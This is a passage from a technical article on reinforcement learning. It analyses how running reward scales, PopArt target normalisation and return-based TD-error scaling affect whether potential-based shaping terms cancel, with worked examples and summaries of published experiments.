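With an all-time average, the drift dies away and any given preference eventually becomes safe, but this can take longer than the training run. Suppose new accumulator values keep arriving with twice the spread of the old ones. The two-step detour, which needs a drift of 1 per cent, is then safe after about 150 steps in each copy of the environment. A detour that holds the potential of 10 for 1,000 steps is safe only after about 150,000. The quadruped training run described earlier took 36,000 steps per copy,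 so it would have ended long before then. With a fixed-rate exponential average, the scale never converges, so training for longer doesn't help.

Even a temporary error may have lasting effects, because the agent's early policy determines what data it learns from next. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Nikishin and colleagues (2022) that early experience can affect an agent's learning long afterwards, a problem known as primacy bias. In the paper's own experiments with progressively tighter limits on unsafe behaviour during training, the agent under the strictest limit learned nothing about the task and settled on not moving. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) measured how sensitive networks were to changes in their parameters on two simulated robots. The sensitivity rose sharply early in training and then fell, even while performance was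 still improving. Neither paper tested reward scales, but both give reasons to worry about drift early in training, when it is largest.

A single action hardly moves a running scale, especially when thousands of copies share it. If the scale's small rises and falls are unrelated to the agent's potential, the residuals are positive as often as negative, so they average out over many episodes and leave only noise. This is a strong argument for a settled scale in a task whose rewards have steady statistics. It doesn't apply to the route example, where the scale consistently rises at the same point in the episode even though no action affects it. That can happen when large rewards tend to arrive at a particular stage of the task, or when all copies start their episodes together.

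The drift can make the agent choose a worse route only if the difference in residual exceeds the difference in return, so the agent loses less return than it gains in residual. In the route example, it gives up 0.1 of task reward for a residual of about 0.2. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) makes a similar point about noisy value estimates. If the gap between two actions' values is large compared with the noise, the agent rarely confuses them, and if the gap is very small, the agent loses little by confusing them. The harm occurs when the gap and the noise are of similar size and neither is small.

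*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* adds that errors can spread between states through the updates, so even an action with a large gap may look best if it leads to a region where the values are badly wrong. Shaping can produce such a region if many neighbouring states have high potentials and the critic lags. The residual can also build up over a long episode, as in the battery loop with an alternating scale, and the limit on the loss is then no longer reassuring.

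### Choosing a smaller potential

The simplest defence is to keep the potentials small. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds for tasks in which an ordinary step gives a reward of $r_\infty$ and reaching the goal gives $r_g$. If the agent's action values all start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the potential should satisfy

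$$r_\infty - (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} < \Phi(s) < r_g - (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$$

Within these bounds, the first updates encourage the agent to end the episode at the goal and discourage it from ending anywhere else. With a goal reward of 1, no reward on other steps and initial values of 0, the potential must lie between 0 and 1. An action gap of 0.1 could then withstand a drift of 10 per cent.

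However, Müller and Kudenko found that a potential much larger in magnitude can help. To offset a mismatch between the ordinary rewards and the initial values, they add $b/(\gamma - 1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds $b$ to the reward of every step except the last. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this lowers the potential of those states by 100.

They tested such offsets on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 per step. They trained a DQN agent ten times per setting, using a potential based on the car's speed. Only $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ led to policies that solved the task reliably, and $b = 1$ gave the best ones. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, values of $b$ at or below 0 worked well, while positive values kept performance close to zero.

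The leak formula gives a rough idea of how a running scale would affect Müller and Kudenko's best Mountain Car setting, although they did not use one. The offset alone makes the final shaping term about +100. If the scale is 2 per cent above the critic's, the leak on that step is about −2, twice the ordinary step reward of −1.

The large offset does less damage to the decision about when to finish. Leaving aside the part of the potential that depends on speed, the offset turns the reward of −1 on ordinary steps into 0 and the final reward into 99. Waiting one more step is better only if $0.99 \times 99/\sigma_{t+1}$ exceeds $99/\sigma_t$, so the scale would have to fall by more than 1 per cent in a single step. Once each copy has run for about 50 steps, an all-time average can't fall that fast.

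Their grid experiments show that early learning can be sensitive to changes that don't affect the optimal policy. A simple agent without a neural network had to cross a 25-by-25 grid to earn a reward of 1, with a potential that pointed straight at the goal. Of the offsets they tried, only $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$ let the agent converge to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. If the code divides the rewards by $\sigma$ but does not rescale the initial values, the matching offset becomes $b = \sigma(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial values of 1, this offset rises from 0.05 to 0.0625 when the scale rises from 1 to 1.25. An offset tuned at one scale may therefore be wrong at another.

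### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a drifting scale under potential-based shaping. Such an experiment would need an unshaped control, because reward scale affects PPO even without shaping. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) added techniques from the DreamerV3 algorithm to PPO. On Atari games, the modified PPO performed about as well as ordinary PPO with clipped rewards, but significantly better than ordinary PPO without clipping.

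An older experiment varied the size of the shaping terms but kept it constant within each run. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, using PPO with 4,096 copies for 1,000 updates of 24 steps each. One group of agents received only the basic rewards, such as those for matching a commanded speed. A second also received direct rewards for upright posture, suitable height and well-placed joints. A third received the same three quantities as potentials. Each group had ten runs.

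All three groups reached similar performance. The potentials brought only a marginal gain in speed, but they cut the variance between runs to 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic rewards. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. Performance depended far less on the weight when the term was a potential. This agrees with the theory for a constant scale, but that theory does not apply when the scale changes between steps.

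They also set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping term but 0.99 in PPO, because training was unstable when the shaping term was discounted. This mismatch is equivalent to a steady drift of about 1 per cent a step and gives the agent a bonus of $0.01\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$ at every step. The agents still learned to run well. The tuned potentials add up to at most 6, so the bonus is at most 0.06 per step, while the rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate can reach 15. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a large mismatch is harmless when the potential is small compared with the task reward.

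*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) tests a potential that changes throughout training because it is the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. For agents that store their values in a table, the paper proves that learning converges if $\eta$ is between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The potential then settles at $\eta/(1+\eta)$ times the true optimal value.

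With $\gamma = 0.99$, the upper limit is about 0.005. In their main experiment, they trained DQN on 40 Atari games with values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 10, far outside the proven range, using five random seeds per setting and 10 million steps per run. With the best non-zero $\eta$ for each game, shaping improved the score by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, and by more than 100 per cent in five of those, but lowered it in six. Choosing the best of six settings after the fact favours the shaped agent, so these counts probably overstate the benefit.

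The result suggests that a critic can keep up with a changing potential. But Adamczyk and colleagues calculate both potentials in each shaping term from the same current estimate. Bahrpeyma describes this kind of recalculation as a sequence of ordinary shaping problems, each with a fixed potential, rather than a failure of the potentials to cancel. Dividing a whole replay batch by one scale is similarly consistent, but a PPO rollout is not, because each step has its own divisor.

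A comparison in *SimBa* (2024) comes closer to that difference, although it concerns observations, not rewards. One method normalised each observation when the agent collected it and stored the result, so a batch could mix observations from different times and scales. *SimBa* identifies this inconsistency as a weakness. Only one tested method matched the performance of fixed statistics taken from expert data, and it kept running statistics without this inconsistency.

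Shaping can help a great deal even when the reward scale moves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar combined exact shaping with a running reward scale in a study of PPO agents, which had to find an opening in a wall or a line of lava on a small grid while seeing only nearby cells. All 160 runs used VecNormalize, with eight copies of the environment and 3 million steps per run. One potential measured the length of the shortest safe path to the goal. In the lava task, agents with this potential learned faster than unshaped ones. Their success rate, averaged over training, was higher by 0.27 with a seven-by-seven view and by 0.35 with a five-by-five view.

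In the wall task with the smaller view, however, three of the ten agents with this potential never learned, while all ten unshaped agents did. The failed agents moved in loops until the time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was a small positive reward that the discounted shaping term adds on every step when the potential is negative. They shifted the potential to make that reward negative, but two of ten agents still failed. They named two other possible causes but did not test them: the scale of the shaping under VecNormalize, and a critic that can't learn the shaped values from the limited view.

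Under the action-gap rule, drift is unlikely to have caused the failures during most of the training. Each of the eight copies took 375,000 steps, and an episode lasted at most 324. Even if new accumulator values had twice the spread of the old ones, the scale would drift by about 5 per cent per full-length episode after 10,000 steps and by about 0.1 per cent at the end of training. The potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, so an agent that never went farther from the goal than its starting point could gain or lose only about 0.05 through a drift of 5 per cent, compared with the 0.94 it earned by reaching the goal in 20 steps. Drift could explain the failures only if it affected what the agents learned in the first few thousand steps, when a new wrapper's scale changes fastest, and they never recovered.

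## Normalising value targets with PopArt

A program can keep the critic's outputs at a convenient size by normalising the value targets, the numbers it trains the critic to predict, instead of dividing the rewards. The best-known method of this kind is PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016.

With shaping, the value target at step $t$ is

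$$Y_t = r_t + F_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate in the units of the reward. The code keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running scale $\sigma$ of these targets. It uses the moving averages from the first section, with $Y_t$ in place of $x_t$. The network learns to predict the normalised target $(Y_t - \mu)/\sigma$, so its output $g(s)$ is a normalised estimate, which the code converts back when it needs a value:

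$$\hat V(s) = \sigma g(s) + \mu$$

Subtracting a mean is harmless here, unlike in a reward wrapper, because the conversion adds it back.

### A bound on every normalised target

If the code updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with a new target before it normalises that target, the result has a limit that doesn't depend on the data:

$$\left|\frac{Y_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_t}{\beta_t}}$$

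To prove this, let $d = Y_t - \mu_{t-1}$ be the distance from the new target to the old mean. The mean moves a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way towards the target, which leaves a distance of $(1-\beta_t)d$. The new variance is $(1-\beta_t)\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \beta_t(1-\beta_t)d^2$, which is at least $\beta_t(1-\beta_t)d^2$. The squared distance divided by the variance is therefore at most $(1-\beta_t)/\beta_t$.

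With $\beta = 0.0001$, every normalised target lies between −100 and 100, even if the robot suddenly receives a reward of a million. With $\beta_t = 1/t$, the limit is $\sqrt{t-1}$, which reaches 1,000 after a million targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore prefer a constant $\beta$, which never becomes too small for the normalisation to adjust to an unexpectedly large target.

A ceiling on $\sigma$ removes the guarantee. When Schaul and colleagues compared PopArt with their own method, they set $\beta$ to 0.001, which would otherwise limit normalised targets to a magnitude of about 32. But they also kept $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 1,000, so a target of −1,000,000, like the one the score reset in Asterix can produce, would normalise to about −1,000.

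A larger $\beta$ tightens the limit but distorts the distribution of the normalised targets and can push their variance well below 1. In their appendix, van Hasselt and colleagues suggest keeping $\beta$ small and multiplying the normalised targets by a separate constant instead. They also give a rule for starting up:

$$\beta_t = \frac{\beta}{1-(1-\beta)^t}$$

The first target gets a weight of 1, so the initial values of the statistics don't matter. The mean then equals that target, and with a small floor under $\sigma$ the normalised target is 0. The second normalised target can't exceed 1 in absolute value. By contrast, a new reward wrapper scaled a first reward of 1 up to 71. Another option is to start with a very large scale, so that the first targets barely change the network and mainly help find the right normalisation.

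### Correcting the last layer

Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would by itself change $\hat V$ in every state, including states that have nothing to do with the new target. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network at the same moment. Suppose that the network ends in a linear layer, so $g(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b$, where $h(s)$ is the output of the layers below. The code replaces the weights and the bias with

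$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

Substituting these into the conversion shows that the estimate stays the same:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}\big(w_{\text{new}}\cdot h(s) + b_{\text{new}}\big) + \mu_{\text{new}} = \sigma\, w\cdot h(s) + \sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}} + \mu_{\text{new}} = \hat V(s)$$

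Suppose $\mu = 20$, $\sigma = 5$, $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, and $h$ is a single number. A target of 30 arrives, and $\beta$ is 0.2, which is far larger than usual but makes the effect visible. The mean becomes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22. The mean of squares goes from 425 to 520, so the new variance is 520 − 484 = 36 and the new scale is 6. The correction sets $w$ to 0.417 and $b$ to −1.167.

| $h(s)$ | Old output | Old estimate | New output | New estimate | New estimate without the correction |
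|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 15 | −1.167 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −0.333 | 20 | 22 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 25 | 28 |

The learning step comes after the correction. If the target of 30 belongs to the state with $h = 4$, its normalised value is (30 − 22)/6 = 1.333 and the network's output is 0.5. The normalised error is 0.833, which is the raw error of 5 divided by the new scale of 6.

### Why the potentials still cancel

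Let $V(s)$ be the true return from $s$ without shaping, and suppose that the critic has learned the shaped values, so $\hat V(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$. The next target is then

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\big(V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential of the next state cancels, and the target equals $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$ on average, so the critic's estimates don't change on average. The target doesn't contain $\mu$ or $\sigma$, because the code adds raw rewards to value estimates converted back to the reward scale and normalises only the sum. If the scale rises by a quarter while the robot's battery is full, the robot still loses exactly what it gained by charging.

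PopArt also avoids reweighting the task, the other problem with a moving reward scale, because its target contains the unscaled reward and the ordinary $\gamma$.

### What the moving scale still changes

The drift still affects how fast the network learns. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent, PopArt produces the same estimates as an unnormalised critic whose updates are multiplied by $1/\sigma^2$ in every layer except the last. This holds for any sequence of scales. If $\sigma$ doubles, the same raw error moves the lower layers a quarter as far. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates themselves, change these factors but don't make the target depend on the scale again.

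In many agents, the critic and the policy share their lower layers. If the code normalises only the critic's errors, a rising scale reduces the critic's influence on those layers relative to the policy's. This can matter because it changes what the layers learn first.

Shaping also has an indirect effect here, because it changes the spread of the targets. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its raw errors are the same as without shaping, but the code divides them by a different scale. With the robot's earlier figures, a potential that predicts returns well lowers the scale from 5 to 4, which increases the normalised errors by a quarter. A potential unrelated to returns raises the scale to about 5.8, which reduces them by about 14 per cent. The critic therefore learns slightly faster with a good potential and more slowly with a poor one.

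### When the output correction is missing

Some programs normalise the targets but never correct the last layer. For simplicity, let $\mu = 0$, and suppose that the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\rho\sigma$ after the critic has learned the shaped values. The network's output stays the same, so the conversion multiplies every estimate by $\rho$, and the next target becomes

$$r_t + F_t + \gamma\rho\big(V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\big) = r_t + \gamma\rho V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma(1-\rho)\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

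The last term is the part of the potential that fails to cancel. A replay buffer that rescales its rewards leaves the same error.

In the earlier choice between two routes, the direct route earns 1.0 and the detour earns 0.9 but passes through a state with a potential of 10. The critic's shaped estimate for that state is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. If the scale falls by 2 per cent without a correction, the estimate becomes −8.918. The target for entering the detour is then 10 − 8.918 = 1.082, against 0.98 for the direct route, so the detour looks better even though it earns less. If the scale rises by 2 per cent, the detour looks worse than it is. Dividing each reward by the scale had the opposite effect, because the residual favoured the detour when the scale rose.

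The missing correction also distorts the task value. The total error in the target is $\gamma(\rho-1)(V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1}))$, which is zero if the potential equals the true value. Shaping can therefore reduce this error when the potential is close to the state's value, but in the route example the two are far apart.

The *PopArtValueNorm* class in PyTorch's TorchRL library has methods that update the statistics, normalise a target and convert an estimate back, but none that corrects the critic's last layer to preserve its outputs. The name "PopArt-style" is therefore a little misleading. The error also depends on how fast the statistics move. The class's default decay of 0.99999 gives a new batch a weight of 0.00001 in the long run. Early in training, a start-up rule like the one above gives the $k$-th batch a weight of about $1/k$.

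Suppose the next state's potential is 10, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a batch arrives with the same mean as before but twice the spread.

| Update of the statistics | Rise in the scale | Shaping error in the next target |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 14% | −1.4 |
| 1,000th | 0.15% | −0.015 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.0015% | −0.00015 |

If the statistics change slowly and the critic keeps up with the accumulated change, the missing correction hardly matters after the first few hundred updates. But the statistics may then remain out of date for most of a run. PyTorch offers an all-time average instead for targets whose distribution is roughly steady, with guidance not to rely on it under a curriculum or a reward-shaping schedule. A fixed potential is not such a schedule, although the states the robot visits may still change.

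Other libraries include the correction by making PopArt part of the network. OpenDILab's teaching code for PPO defines PopArt as a linear layer for the end of the network. The layer in DI-engine also holds its own weights and bias. Its default $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the newest data as much weight as all earlier data combined, so without the correction the estimates would change drastically from one update to the next.

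### Old copies and rewards that arrive already scaled

DQN and similar algorithms calculate their targets with a target network, an older copy of the critic that the program refreshes occasionally. The copy's last layer matches the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at the time of copying. If the program converts the copy's output with the current $\mu$ and $\sigma$, it makes the same error as with no correction, and the error grows until the next refresh.

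Suppose the spread of the targets doubles just after a refresh, $\beta$ is 0.0001, and the next refresh comes 10,000 updates later. By then the scale has risen by 70 per cent, and the shaping error in the target is about −6.9 for a next state with a potential of 10. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a target network and a $\beta$ of about 0.0001 in their Atari experiments, but they don't specify in the main text which statistics they used with the copy. A program can avoid the problem by storing the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the copy, or by correcting the copy's last layer whenever the statistics change.

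PopArt can't repair rewards that another part of the program has already altered. If NormalizeReward divides each reward by a running scale before PopArt builds the target, the shaping terms have already left a residual in the rewards, and PopArt accurately learns the value of the distorted task.

A fixed but non-linear change to the rewards also stops the potentials from cancelling. In experiments on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* squashes each reward with the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 for large inputs, and then weights positive rewards by 5 and negative ones by 0.3. Those tasks had no battery to charge, but with the warehouse robot's shaping terms, charging from 0 to 10 would add about 5 and draining would subtract at most 0.3. The robot would therefore gain at least 4.7 from every loop,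 even if $\sigma$ stayed constant. To cancel, shaping terms need to reach the target through linear operations with one common factor.

### The first experiments

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the two halves of the method on a small prediction problem without any agent. A network with three hidden layers of ten units had to output the value of a 16-digit binary number. Most inputs lay between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. They compared ordinary gradient descent, rescaled targets without the output correction, and full PopArt. They tuned the step sizes for each method and repeated the runs 50 times.

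Ordinary gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable on the rare large targets, so it learned slowly between them. Rescaling alone allowed a step size ten times as large, but its errors were high after each large target because updating the statistics changed the outputs for all the small numbers. PopArt used the same larger step size and performed much better.

The best $\beta$ also differed, at 0.0001 without the correction and about 0.32 with it. By the bound above, the normalised target could reach 100 with the first value but only about 1.5 with the second. The correction therefore lets the statistics update fast enough to keep the normalised target small when the raw target jumps. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the output correction, though it comes from a toy problem designed to require it.

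The main experiment used Double DQN on 57 Atari games. For each game, the researchers took the median over training of the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the errors change the network's weights. Across the middle 95 per cent of games, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards and almost four with clipped rewards. With PopArt and unclipped rewards, they ranged from about 1 to 20, less than two orders of magnitude, so a single step size could suit nearly all the games.

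The scores improved much less evenly. After 200 million frames, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was +0.4 per cent and the mean was +34 per cent, so a few large gains account for most of the mean. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which are worth far more than pellets but count the same after clipping. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership and reach the next level quickly. This earned many points at once, but fewer in the long run than the clipped agent's safer habit of shooting at everything. The comparison therefore mixes a change in scaling method with a change in task.

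The conference reviewers of van Hasselt and colleagues' paper raised related objections. One asked for a comparison with an agent that knew the right scale and shift in advance. Another pointed out that scores fell in many games and asked for comparisons with other adaptive methods. A third wanted to see PopArt combined with clipped rewards.

### One network for many games

Two years later, Hessel and colleagues met the third reviewer's request in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, training a single network to play all 57 games. They started from IMPALA, an agent in which many parallel programs play and one learner updates the network. Games with large or frequent rewards produce large errors and dominate the training of the shared network. Clipping the rewards does not solve this, because some games give a reward of 1 far more often than others.

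Hessel and colleagues gave the critic one output for each game, with its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ and its own last-layer correction. They also divided the error in the policy's update by $\sigma_i$:

$$\frac{G_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - g_i(s_t) = \frac{G_t - \hat V_i(s_t)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $G_t$ is a return estimated from the rewards in the rollout and the converted value of a later state. All the errors from one game in an update have the same divisor, so the potentials would cancel in them as they do in the critic's targets. However, the scale does change how much each game influences the shared network. If a designer added shaping to one game and this reduced its $\sigma_i$ from 5 to 4, errors in that game would count for 25% more relative to errors in the other games.

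The scores below are scaled so that a random player scores 0 and a human scores 100. The Atari results are medians over the games, and the DeepMind Lab results are means over the tasks, with each task's score capped at 100.

| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards, random starts | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari, unclipped rewards, random starts | 0.3% | 107.0% |
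| Atari, unclipped rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DeepMind Lab, training levels | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepMind Lab, test levels | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Giving the critic 57 outputs also enlarges the network, so Hessel and colleagues trained a control with separate outputs but no normalisation. This control scored slightly worse than plain IMPALA, which rules out the extra outputs as the cause of the gain. The evidence for normalisation is stronger here than in the single-game experiment, since there is an obvious reason for it to help when one network has to learn from rewards of many sizes at once.

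The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling, and in Crazy Climber and Q*bert the statistics rose through several orders of magnitude during training. Hessel and colleagues updated the statistics after each learning step, so the bound on normalised targets doesn't apply to the step in which a surprising target first appears. Updating before the step would be safer, but they found it unnecessary.

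### Value normalisation in current use

Later work also applied PopArt to agents that learn a single task. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that a population of agents playing Capture the Flag on randomly generated levels earned consistently higher rewards with PopArt than without it, averaged over 25 runs.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) had the larger influence. Yu and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the critic can use information that individual agents lack. The critic learns normalised targets, and the code converts its outputs back to reward units before calculating advantages. Normalisation was critical to good performance in their ablations on a game called Spread, where returns ranged from below −200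 to 0. In several StarCraft battles, it improved the final result or reduced the variation between runs. They concluded that it never hurt training and made it the first of their five recommendations.

PopArt follows the order of operations that shaping needs. It normalises the critic's training target, but converts the critic's output back to the original scale before using it in a target or a TD error. The documentation for PyTorch's *ValueNorm* describes the same procedure. Without the conversion, the code would add raw shaping terms to normalised values, and the potentials would not cancel even at a constant scale, unless $\sigma$ were 1.

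MAPPO with PopArt remains a standard choice in applied work. *DRL-Based Secure Transmission for Rotatable Antenna-Enabled Low-Altitude ISAC Systems* (2026) adds PopArt to a system that points antennas, because reward sizes can differ between agents and time steps. Other programs normalise only what the policy is trained on. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) describes a PPO agent that standardises the advantages within each mini-batch but builds the critic's targets from the original ones. This also keeps shaping intact, because every advantage in a mini-batch is shifted by the same mean and divided by the same number, and neither enters the critic's targets. But it doesn't help a critic that struggles with large targets.

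How much normalisation helps depends on how well the critic is trained. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), dividing the rewards by a running scale improved a basic policy-gradient agent when the critic took 1 or 10 learning steps per iteration, but had no significant effect when it took 100. The paper attributes the benefit to smaller errors in the value estimates.

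If that explanation is right, normalising the targets should bring much of the same benefit without changing the rewards, and a well-trained critic may need neither. The experiment didn't include PopArt, so this is an inference. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of potential-based shaping either. The reasons to combine shaping with PopArt are the algebra, which is exact, and separate evidence that PopArt doesn't harm most agents.

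A test in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows one limit of the method. The paper trained A2C, a simple actor-critic agent, on the small game Catch with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Scores are averages over 12 runs, and a score near 0 is no better than random play.

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
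| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt helped the agent when rewards were very large but not when they were very small, and it slightly reduced performance when rewards were already a good size. One possible cause of the failure on small rewards is a floor under $\sigma$. In PyTorch's normaliser, for example, a constant added to the variance keeps $\sigma$ above 0.003, three times the size of a reward of 0.001. Another possible cause is that the policy still learns from unnormalised advantages, which are then tiny compared with any bonus for varied actions. If the shaped rewards are that small, a designer can multiply the task reward and the shaping term by the same fixed constant before training, which leaves the cancellation exact.

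## Dividing temporal-difference errors: return-based scaling

PopArt has to rewrite the critic's last layer whenever its scale moves. A program can avoid that step if it leaves the rewards, the value targets and the critic's units alone and divides only the TD error, just before the critic learns from it:

$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{\delta_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Schaul and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name return-based scaling. They listed six places where a program could apply a divisor: rewards, targets, errors, losses, gradients and weight updates. In a simple agent many of these are equivalent, but components such as gradient clipping respond differently to each. Scaling early gives every later component numbers of a convenient size, but scaling the rewards or targets would change the units of the critic's estimates, so they chose the error as the earliest point that doesn't change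 those units.

### Why one standard deviation misleads

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards does not account for constant offsets or the discount factor $\gamma$. If a second robot receives a reward 1 higher than the first on every step, their rewards have the same standard deviation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, their returns can differ by almost 100, and the second robot's critic must also learn how many steps remain. A larger $\gamma$ also leads to larger returns but does not change the standard deviation of the rewards.

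The standard deviation of the returns does not depend on their order. Without discounting, four rewards of 1 give returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Rewards of −2, 3, −2 and 3 give returns of 2, 4, 1 and 3, which have the same standard deviation. But in the second case the critic's estimate has to jump by 2 or 3 between neighbouring states, which is harder for a neural network to fit and produces larger TD errors.

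### A variance in which the discount is random

Schaul and colleagues instead estimated the variance of the TD error itself, early in training, from the rewards and returns alone. Write $R$ for the reward, and $V$ and $V'$ for the critic's estimates of the present and next states. The error splits into three parts:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V' - V = R + \gamma(V' - V) - (1-\gamma)V$$

An untrained critic's estimates carry little information about the reward, so they treated the three parts as independent and added their variances.

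They also treated $\gamma$ as a random variable. Even if the programmer fixes the discount at 0.9, it is effectively 0 on the last step of an episode, because no next state follows. For independent $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(XY) = \mathbb{E}[X]^2\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$$

With $\bar\gamma$ for the average discount, the variance of the last part of the error is therefore

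$$\operatorname{Var}\big((1-\gamma)V\big) \approx (1-\bar\gamma)^2\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]$$

The next step replaces the statistics of the estimates with those of the returns $G$, on the assumption that the two have similar sizes. The middle part, $\gamma(V'-V)$, then contributes only more terms of the same kinds. Schaul and colleagues dropped constant factors between 1 and 3, and also the term $(1-\bar\gamma)^2\operatorname{Var}(G)$, which is usually small compared with the variance of the rewards. This leaves

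$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The second term accounts for the ends of episodes. On most steps, the value estimates for consecutive states largely offset each other, but on the last step there is no next-state estimate to offset the current one, so the error can be as large as a whole return. If episodes last $T$ steps on average and the discount is near 1, $\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)$ is about $1/T$. With returns of about 100 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the second term is about 10, which is the mean square of one error of 100 and 999 errors of zero.

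### The scale for one episode

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a parcel on the last step of its four-step episode, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and charges of 6, 4, 9, 7 and finally 0. The discounts on the four steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so their variance is 0.152.

| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0, 0, 10 | −2.4, 4.1, −2.7, 3 |
| Returns | 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 | 1.29, 4.1, 0, 3 |
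| Variance of the rewards | 18.75 | 9.47 |
| Mean squared return | 74.94 | 6.87 |
| $\sigma$ | 5.49 | 3.24 |

The program computes these statistics from all the data since the start of training, so there is no averaging rate to tune. Schaul and colleagues needed 64-bit numbers to compute the variances accurately.

Before the agent has received any reward, $\sigma$ is zero, so the program divides by at least $\sigma_V$, the spread of the critic's outputs at the start of training, which is typically about 0.01. In an agent with many parallel programs, the learner may also draw the first large reward from the replay buffer before the statistics include it. The scaled error for a first parcel would then be about 10/0.01 = 1,000. To prevent this, the program also computes $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ by applying the same formula to the current batch, and divides by the largest of $\sigma$, $\sigma_V$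 and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$. If the parcel is the only reward among 100 transitions, $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is about 1 and the scaled error is about 10. With shaping, the robot rarely needs the minimum of $\sigma_V$, because a change in its charge gives it a non-zero reward almost immediately.

### Why shaping survives the division

Let $\hat V$ be the critic's estimate in the shaped task, whether or not it is accurate, and define $U(s) = \hat V(s) + \Phi(s)$. The shaped TD error is

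$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$$

This is the error of an unshaped critic whose estimate is $U$. Dividing it by any positive number has the same effect as changing the critic's step size. The error still contains the raw reward and the ordinary $\gamma$, so a moving scale doesn't alter the effective discount.

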